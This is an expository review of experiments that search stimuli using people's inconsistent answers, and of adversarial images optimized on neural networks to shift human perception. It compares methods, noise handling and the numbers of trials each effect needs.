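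Studies of random classifiers define a successful attack differently, so their attack rates are hard to compare. Lucas and colleagues count an attack as successful if it causes a single error in repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues require the classifier's average output to be wrong, and Athalye and colleagues require ten errors out of ten. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measure the distance to the point where the original label and a wrong one are equally likely. That point corresponds to a person's category boundary, and chance errors alone cannot make an attack look successful by this measure.

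## Experiments that run a search loop on people's answers

The attacks in the previous section involved no people, but psychologists, designers and medical engineers have run searches in which each human answer helps determine the next stimulus. They usually ask people to move a stimulus toward a description, such as "a happy face," and do not try to mislead them. The statistical problem is much the same, because the searcher still has to find a good direction from inconsistent answers.

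### Inconsistent choices as a source of randomness

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a standard way to sample from a complicated probability distribution by taking a random walk among its possible states. At each step, a computer proposes a change and accepts or rejects it at random, with odds that depend on how probable the new state is compared with the old one. In the long run, the walk visits each state in proportion to its probability. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths replaced the computer's random decision with a person's choice.

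Each trial shows two objects, the current one and a proposed alternative, and the person picks the one that seems to belong to a category. Let p be the probability of an object within that category. The model of the person's choice is

P(accept) = p(new)^γ / (p(new)^γ + p(old)^γ)

where γ measures how consistent the person is. If the new object is three times as probable as the old one, a person with a γ of 1 accepts it 75% of the time, and a person with a γ of 2 accepts it 90% of the time. The walk then visits objects in proportion to p^γ. It needs the inconsistency, because someone who always chose the better object would move to the nearest peak and stay there.

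Sanborn and Griffiths tested this on 50 people, using drawings of fish that varied only in height. Participants learned that fish from a farm had similar heights, while ocean fish could be any size. They then chose which of two fish came from the farm, in three interleaved walks of about 80 choices each. The researchers dropped eight people because their walks never crossed, which suggested that the walks had not converged, and two for other reasons. For the remaining 40, the average height in the walks was close to the average they had learned, but the heights tended to vary more than the ones they had learned.

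Imperfect perception or a γ below 1 could explain the extra spread. For a bell-shaped category, the walk's standard deviation is the category's divided by √γ, so a γ of 0.25 would double the spread.

The random walk is useful for mapping a category but inefficient for finding its best example, especially in many dimensions. In a second experiment, people chose between stick-figure animals, each defined by nine adjustable numbers. If γ is 1 and the category is bell-shaped, a typical figure from a nine-dimensional walk would lie about three standard deviations from the center. Averaging the figures removes most of this scatter. For the one participant whose results Sanborn and Griffiths show, the averages looked like the intended giraffes, horses, cats and dogs.

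### Sliders and pooled answers

*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) uses a slider to get more information from each answer than a two-way choice provides. The slider controls one dimension of the stimulus, such as the lightness of a color, and the participant moves it to the position that best fits a word. The next step starts from the new stimulus and adjusts another dimension.

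In their model, each slider position has a fixed value plus random noise, and the participant picks the position with the highest total. The noise includes both a person's inconsistency and differences in taste between people. With little noise, the method moves toward the best stimulus one dimension at a time, but with more noise it keeps moving among the good ones.

To reduce the noise, Harrison and colleagues collected several settings of the same slider and passed their average to the next step. They tested this with eight words, including "lavender" and "sunset," in a three-dimensional color space. Each search had 30 steps, and a new group of people rated how well the resulting colors matched the words. Sliders produced better-matching colors than two-way choices and did so faster, even after accounting for the extra time a slider takes. Averaging ten settings per step improved the ratings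 further.

The averaged searches used 300 answers each, compared with 30 for the others, so this result does not show that averaging is the best use of a fixed number of answers. If the best position on each slider does not depend on the others, averaging ten settings at every step reduces the error in the final stimulus by a factor of about three, but so does running the search ten times longer without averaging and taking the mean of the stimuli it visits. Harrison and colleagues prefer to average at each step in complicated spaces, where the mean of several good stimuli may be a poor one. Averaging at each step also requires the computer to generate fewer stimuli.

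In their most ambitious experiment, the researchers searched for faces that looked, for example, "serious" or "trustworthy." Raw images had too many dimensions to search, so they used a neural network that generates faces and let participants adjust only ten of its main dimensions. Each of the 18 searches ran for 50 steps and averaged five answers per step. Ratings from other people showed that one pass through the ten dimensions, or about 50 answers, was enough to capture the intended impression.

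In an experiment on emotional speech, listeners adjusted seven properties of a recorded sentence, such as its pitch and duration. Each search used only one person's answers, without averaging. Ratings again rose during the first pass through the properties and then leveled off. The results were similar when a different person made each adjustment.

### Breeding facial expressions

Genetic algorithms let a participant judge several stimuli at once. For example, the participant selects the faces closest to a target emotion, and the computer combines and randomly alters them to make the next set.

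Carlisi, Reed and colleagues (2021), in *Using genetic algorithms to uncover individual differences*, showed 105 people six rounds of ten computer-generated faces for each of four emotions. Participants picked three faces per round and marked the best one. The faces varied along 42 dimensions, such as how far the jaw was open.

Sixty participants repeated every search about half an hour later and again after a month or more. This was a double-pass experiment on whole searches instead of single answers. Carlisi and colleagues report moderate to good reliability, with coefficients between 0.42 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect. However, the coefficients are based on how far each face was from the group's typical face, and two very different faces can be equally far from it.

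Their direct comparison of the faces was less favorable. The correlations they report imply that two happy faces by the same person were more alike than two by different people in roughly 65% of comparisons, and that this fell to about 55% for the other three emotions, where chance would give 50%. People therefore had recognizable preferences, but much of what distinguished one final face from another would not recur if the same person searched again. Both the person's inconsistency and the algorithm's random changes could have contributed to this variation.

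In *Genetic algorithms reveal profound individual differences in emotion recognition*, Binetti, Roubtsova and colleagues (2022) used more realistic faces with 149 features, of which 46 could move independently. Their 336 participants saw ten faces at a time, could select as many as they liked, and made a final choice on the eleventh screen. This took four to five minutes per emotion. Participants rated their final faces between 5.4 and 5.8 out of 7 on average.

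To check whether the differences between people came from the algorithm, Binetti and colleagues simulated searches that all aimed at the same face. About 94% of the differences between the faces participants arrived at were larger than the average difference between simulated ones. Random changes by the algorithm therefore cannot explain most of the variation. Because the simulated target was fixed, the comparison does not show how much of the variation came from people choosing inconsistently.

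It is also hard to tell whether these searches converged. In the experiment by Binetti and colleagues, the variance of the selected faces stopped changing within seven screens. But breeding from a few selected faces makes the population more uniform even if the selections are poor, so a stable population may not have reached the best face. Carlisi and colleagues also made the changes finer in later rounds, and they say future work should test whether six rounds are enough.

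Other versions of the method limit the effect of a mistaken choice. In *Expression perceptive fields explain individual differences in the recognition of facial emotions*, each new set of ten faces includes the previous best match, five faces bred from the selections and four new ones. Participants judge the previous best match again, so they can drop a face they chose by chance, although they can also drop a good one. In *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness*, participants compare each face in the population with one altered version, so a mistaken choice affects only that member of the population.

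### Modeling the noise in pairwise choices

Preference-based Bayesian optimization also uses comparisons, but it fits a statistical model to all the answers so far. One application is tuning retinal implants, which stimulate the eye electrically so that blind people see spots of light. The spots differ in size and shape between patients, so a stimulation pattern that looks like an 8 to one patient may look like a smear to another.

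Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, modeled an implant with 225 electrodes and three settings for each. That makes 675 numbers per image, too many for Bayesian optimization, which usually handles fewer than 30. They trained a neural network that computes all 675 settings from the desired image and 13 numbers describing the patient, so the search has to find only those 13.

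On each trial, the patient compares the results of two candidate sets of numbers. The model assigns every set a value g and assumes that

P(choose the first) = G(g₁ − g₂)

where G is again the cumulative bell curve. The model assumes that similar sets have similar values, so each answer also provides information about nearby candidates, and noise averages out without repeated comparisons. The next trial pits the current favorite against the set for which the model is most uncertain about the patient's choice probability. If the model already knows that two sets are equally good, it has nothing to gain from comparing them again, however unpredictable the answer is.

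Granley and colleagues tested this on simulated patients. A choice was nearly random if the simulated patient chose one option with a probability between 35% and 65%. When up to 48% of choices were nearly random, results were almost as good as without noise. When two-thirds were, the search did about as well as guessing the 13 numbers, or slightly better.

Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, repeated the test with 17 students who saw simulated implant images on a screen. Each student made 60 comparisons, choosing which of two images looked more like a named digit. The students then compared the tuned settings with untuned alternatives, and 16 of the 17 preferred the tuned ones. In two harder versions, where the model's assumptions about the patient were wrong, all 17 preferred the tuned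 settings in the first and 14 did in the second.

The error between the image and the target fell to 0.27 in the human searches, compared with 0.07 in the simulations. Guessing the 13 numbers had given errors of 0.25 to 1.1 in the simulations, so if the two error measures are comparable, the students' searches ended near the low end of the range for guessing. The students made the same choice as a simulated patient on only about half of the trials, as expected by chance.

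Schoinas and colleagues conclude that people were judging something other than pixel-by-pixel accuracy, which is plausible because the students clearly preferred the results. But only a double-pass test could have shown how much of the disagreement came from a different but consistent criterion and how much from internal noise.

### People as judges of similarity

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes a search for images that a neural network misclassified but that still looked like the original. A person judged the similarity, which attackers usually measure with a formula.

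The search uses an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, which draws candidate images from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the best ones. The computer hides every candidate that the network still classifies correctly. From the rest, the participant picks the images that look most like the original, and the computer uses these to generate the next set.

The paper gives around 10 questions per search, but the actual runs varied. Searches that changed only the strength of red, green and blue across the whole image took three rounds of up to 20 images, with five picks per round. Those that changed individual pixels took 100 or 180 rounds of four images, with two picks per round.

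Internal noise could do little harm in this design. The computer checks the network's label exactly, so an inconsistent participant would still end up with a misclassified image, though it might look less like the original. The participant also had limited influence over the pixels. Choosing two images out of four provides at most 2.6 bits of information, so 180 rounds provide at most 465 bits, while each image had 1,024 adjustable pixels. Random variation and the network's labels must have determined most of the pattern.

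Salamati and colleagues checked whether people agree about similarity. Twenty participants each picked the five closest matches from sets of up to 20 images. The reported spread implies that two participants typically shared about 4.2 of their five picks. Random picks from a full set of 20 would share 1.25 on average. Some sets were smaller because they included only misclassified images, and chance agreement would be higher for those. Participants did not judge the same set twice, so the result does not show how consistent each person was.

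### What the searches have in common

The table compares the number of dimensions and answers in each search.

| Search | Dimensions | Answers in one search | Treatment of noise | Evidence of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanborn and Griffiths, fish | 1 | About 240 choices | Used as the random step | Separate walks met for most people |
| Harrison and colleagues, colors | 3 | 300 slider settings | Average of ten people's settings | Ratings rose |
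| Harrison and colleagues, faces | 10 | 250 slider settings | Average of five settings | Good ratings after one pass |
| Schoinas and colleagues, implant images | 13 | 60 choices | Statistical model of choices | Error fell, but less than in simulations |
| Carlisi and colleagues, expressions | 42 | 6 rounds of ten faces | Three selections per round | Not tested directly |
| Binetti and colleagues, expressions | 46 | 11 screens of ten faces | Several selections per screen | Variance stable within seven screens |
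| Salamati and colleagues, pixels | 1,024 or more | 100 or 180 rounds of four images | Two selections per round | Misclassification checked by the network |

Except for the one that relied mainly on the network, every search had fewer than 50 dimensions and depended on someone having chosen dimensions that matter to people, such as the shape of a mouth. With 46 dimensions, a typical noise level and strong changes, the formula for the number of trials gives about 87 single answers for a rough estimate of the best direction. A few hundred answers can therefore be enough even if people are not unusually consistent.

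*Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (2026) directly tested the effect of a smaller search space with human participants. They tried to match ten target wheels, making 20 selections for each. For nearly the whole search, they came closer with five adjustable dimensions than with nine. Part of the benefit may have come from how the five-dimensional space was built, since it also excluded many designs that could not exist as wheels.

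The form of the question matters too. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that choices between two images require far more feedback than choices among several, but that results were poor with ten options. The paper attributes this to preferences becoming unreliable when people have too much choice. The facial-expression studies also showed ten faces at a time, but they let participants select several.

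Short searches are also easier on participants. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), people guided an AI system that summarized news articles or adjusted the colors of images. The first four rounds used widely spread settings to give the optimizer a starting point. Participants could stop once they were satisfied, and no session ran longer than 20 rounds. Twenty rounds would be too few for a search that estimated a direction in thousands of dimensions.

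### What pooling hides

Averaging answers across people removes the differences between them along with their internal noise. Averaging one person's repeated answers estimates that person's typical answer, provided the answers are independent, while averaging many people's answers estimates a group average that may not suit anyone. For example, if half of a group thinks a frightened face has a wide-open mouth and the other half thinks the lips are pressed together, averaging their slider settings would produce a half-open mouth.

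Harrison and colleagues also tried passing on the region of the slider that people chose most often instead of the mean, which would avoid the half-open mouth. But with only five or ten answers, a few people can determine which region that is.

The facial-expression studies show that such differences can be so large that a search that succeeded for one person could fail for most others. Carlisi and colleagues asked 108 other people to name the emotions in a sample of the final faces. These raters correctly named 92% of happy faces and 81% of angry ones, but only 61% of sad faces and 31% of fearful ones. They most often described fearful faces as "sad."

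Binetti and colleagues found a related effect when 35 participants identified expressions that others had made. Accuracy was significantly lower than expected only for the faces least like the participant's own version of the emotion. Moderate differences between people's versions may therefore not matter much if the stimulus is clear.

A searcher who wants an image that misleads most viewers can use the group's average and accept that the image will fail on some people. Misleading one particular person requires that person's answers, or evidence that others judge such images in the same way. White and Burge's observers made similar recurring errors, so pooling their answers would have hidden less individual variation than it did for fearful faces.

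### Small changes to pixels

No published study appears to have optimized small pixel-level changes directly on people's answers about what an image shows. Salamati and colleagues changed pixels, but their participants judged similarity, and the changes were meant to fool the network. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), people filled in a four-by-four board one tile at a time, choosing red or blue so that the board would follow a simple rule. Each board passed to a new person after every answer. This procedure searched over individual picture elements, but there were only 16, and every change was obvious.

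Psychologists have used a method called reverse correlation to estimate a direction of change from answers to random patterns of pixel noise, much as label-only attacks do. But experimenters normally choose the patterns in advance and don't use the result to start another round. Binetti and colleagues say the method needs so many trials that it is hard to use on many people.

For a small image, such a search may need few enough trials to be practical. If the changes to a 32-by-32 black-and-white image were as strong as the observer's constant noise, a rough direction estimate would take about 2,000 answers, which one person could give in about two hours. If the changes were a tenth as strong, it would take about 55,000 answers, or 50 hours. The 290,000 answers calculated earlier for a 224-by-224 color image would be 56 per person if split among the 5,178 participants in Harrison and colleagues'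 experiments. Each figure is for a single direction estimate, and a search would normally need several.

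## Experiments that search on a model and test on people

Researchers can avoid people's inconsistent answers during the search by running it entirely on a neural network and showing people only the finished image. Internal noise then increases the number of trials needed to test that image but adds none to the search.

Searching on a model saves many human trials. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) modified photographs with about 150,000 adjustable numbers each. They took up to 2,000 gradient steps per image and could produce 100 images in five minutes. Estimating a single direction of change from human answers would require about 290,000 trials at typical noise levels.

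The tradeoff is that the search depends on the network's errors carrying over to people. Neither more trials nor a perfectly consistent observer would improve the cosine between the network's direction of change and the person's own gradient. But the cosine doesn't have to be high. A random direction in 150,000 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.002 with the person's gradient, so a network with a cosine of 0.05 would be about 25 times better than random noise.

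### Brief glimpses

An image that fools several networks is more likely to fool a network not used in the search. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues therefore optimized each image against ten networks at once. They also gave the networks a first layer that blurred the image toward its edges, as the eye does. The optimization changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness levels, which is enough to see. Two other networks then chose the intended class for 57 to 89% of the images.

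The 38 participants made the two-way choices described earlier after seeing each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds. As a control, some images had the same pattern of changes turned upside down, which barely affected the networks. In another condition, neither label was correct; for example, participants had to call an airplane altered toward "dog" either a cat or a dog. They chose the intended label more often than chance, so the changes did more than make images harder to see. This bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

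*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same data, the altered images raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. By the power calculation used earlier, detecting a difference in the middle of this range takes about 400 to 900 answers per condition, depending on how often people misjudge the control images. The participants gave at least 5,300 answers in total.

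Elsayed and colleagues believed that their images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested 50 people on cats and dogs without a time limit and still found a higher error rate on the altered images, 13.5% compared with 8.9% for the control. They note that the changes may have covered important parts of the animals.

### Small changes and unlimited time

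Agreement between people and networks can also come from guessing. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak and seemed to reflect educated guesses based on features such as color. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and labels.

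Veerabadran and colleagues designed their main experiments to make such guesses less useful. In one, 389 people viewed two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. For example, one version of an omelet photograph might be altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck." Participants judged which version looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. A participant who always chose the more distorted version would score 50% overall.

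The largest change to any pixel value was 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Participants viewed the images on their own screens, at different sizes and angles, so the researchers used expectation over transformation to find changes that still worked after random rotation, shifting and resizing. This method averaged over variation that a computer could simulate, but it did not account for the viewers' internal noise.

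With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the intended version on 52% of trials, and a network that was not used in the search chose it on 85.3%. Detecting the effect in people takes about 4,900 answers, while 13 would be enough to detect it in the network. Each participant completed 96 scored trials, so if the four sizes of change were equally common, the experiment collected about 9,300 answers for each size.

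The bias grew with the size of the changes. It averaged 5 to 7 percentage points across all four sizes, and a bias that small takes about 540 answers to detect. People also preferred changes from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of an image, over changes from another kind of network on about 61% of trials. The changes from self-attention networks followed the edges of objects more closely.

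### Networks trained to resist attack

Gaziv and colleagues found much stronger effects by searching on networks that had undergone adversarial training. They measured the size of a change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Their main limit was 30, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of 30 is equivalent to shifting every pixel value by about 20 of 255 levels.

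The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterward, and chose among nine animal categories. At the limit of 30, about 90% of their answers did not match the original animal. When the search aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Images from an ordinary network had little effect at the same limit. The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports that random noise of this size raised errors only from 11.6% to 13.4%.

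These effects are so large that six or seven answers per condition would be enough to detect them. In a test with somewhat smaller changes, results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so some of the images may be less like illusions than like pictures that now resemble a different animal.

The same kind of network can make images easier to recognize. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photographs to strengthen the correct category and showed them to 62 people for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy across 16 animal categories rose from 75% to 84%. Standard tools for improving contrast and lighting changed the images more but had no significant effect.

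### Models fitted to human answers

More recent work has tried to provoke disagreement between people. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated handwritten digits on the category boundaries of networks. In one version, they searched for an image that one network would classify as a 3 and another as a 7, while a diffusion model kept the image looking like handwriting. They collected 116,715 answers to 19,943 images from 246 people. On average, for almost 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

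A network's accuracy did not predict its influence on people. Two of the five networks steered people to the intended digit almost 60% of the time and two others only about 30% of the time, although all four recognized 97 to 99% of ordinary digits.

Each image received only about six answers, all from different people, so the disagreement could reflect either internal noise or lasting differences between viewers. Wei and colleagues provide some evidence of lasting differences. They trained a separate network on each participant's answers, which improved predictions by about five percentage points over a network trained on the whole group. Predictions improved for 241 of the 246 participants.

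They then used such networks to generate images for particular pairs of people, which one member of the pair should read as one digit and the other as a different digit. Eighteen participants each judged about 500 digits. The share of images that split a pair between the two digits rose by only about three percentage points over the first set. When an image split a pair, the split went in the intended direction about 12 percentage points more often. Noisy answers increase the number of trials this design needs before the test, because the network has to learn from them. But the researchers collect those trials only once and can then generate any number of images.

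The newest study, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, shows that adversarial training does not guarantee a good model of people. It set four adversarially trained networks against each other and had viewers choose between two networks' categories. Every answer that matched one network contradicted the other, so the four had to average 50%. All four scored about that, which mainly shows that none was clearly closer to people than the others. Seventeen other networks that played no part in the search are a better test. They matched 67% of individual answers on average, while two people matched each other 81% of the time.

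### Answers needed for each effect

The table uses the same standard as the earlier power calculation. It assumes that answers are independent, so the true requirements are somewhat higher where people or images differ.

| Experiment | Size of change | Effect | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Up to 32 levels | Errors up by 4 to 9 points | 400 to 900 per condition |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest changes | Up to 2 levels | Intended choice on 52% of trials instead of 50% | 4,900 |
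| Gaziv and colleagues, any wrong animal | About 20 levels | Errors up from about 12% to 90% | 7 per condition |
| Gaziv and colleagues, a particular animal | About 20 levels | Intended choice on 60% of trials instead of 11% | 6 |
| Talbot and colleagues | About 13 levels | Accuracy up from 75% to 84% | 310 per condition |
| Wei and colleagues, images for pairs of people | New images | Splits in the intended direction up by 12 points | 260 splits per set, if the starting rate was 50% |

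### An average bias or a changed perception

An effect that is clear across a group can be hard to detect in any one member. If people choose the intended version 52% of the time, someone who judges 24 pairs will choose it about 12.5 times on average, compared with 12 by chance. Showing the bias in that person alone would take 4,900 answers, or more than four hours at 1,100 an hour. Across a million people who each make one choice, the same bias would shift about 20,000 choices toward the intended version. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this as a possible risk, although they tested only judgments such as which picture looks more like a cat.

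Different patterns of individual responses could also produce the same average. Every pair of images might shift every viewer's judgment very slightly, with internal noise hiding the shift on most trials. In that case, people who judged the same pairs twice would repeat their answer only 50.1% of the time. If instead 4% of the pairs always drew the intended answer and the rest drew random ones, people would repeat their answer 52% of the time. If people had a firm preference about every pair, and slightly more than half of those preferences favored the intended version, they would repeat their answer close to 100% of the time.

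A double-pass experiment could distinguish these cases, but none of these studies reports one. Veerabadran and colleagues checked whether a few unusual images produced the effect and found no sign that they did. But they had only about 24 answers per image, so sampling error alone would spread the rates for individual images by about 10 percentage points, enough to hide a small group of effective ones.

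The results of Gaziv and colleagues come much closer to showing a reliable change in one person's perception, because most answers changed. Even so, a 60% rate could mean that 60% of the images work on everyone or that every image works 60% of the time. The 2026 study showed each participant 30 images twice, which could help distinguish these cases, but it used the repeats to screen out careless participants.

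### Two readings

On one reading, people were protected from earlier optimized images by the poor match between ordinary networks and human vision, not by response noise. The strongest evidence is the comparison between networks in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. Images from the ordinary network and the adversarially trained network had the same size limit, viewing time and pool of observers. Internal noise was presumably similar for both sets, but only the adversarially trained network's images changed most answers. With a better model, a few noisy answers are enough to confirm that an image works.

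The results for the smallest changes suggest the other reading, in which people resist such changes for reasons other than noise. If internal noise caused all the inconsistency, a 52% preference would mean that the two versions differ by only about 0.07 standard deviations of that noise. A clear photograph might lie three standard deviations from the category boundary, so the change would cover about 2% of the distance. Removing the noise would not help the attacker, because a noise-free observer would name the photograph correctly every time. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few errors when they classified single images, even with changes of 16 levels.

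The second reading fits the existing data on small changes, but those data cannot rule out that some small change would work. Gaziv and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, because a better model of human vision might find changes of the same size with stronger effects. Before their experiment, researchers generally assumed that people were robust to any change below the experiment's limit of 30, and the weak effects of images from ordinary networks seemed to support this.
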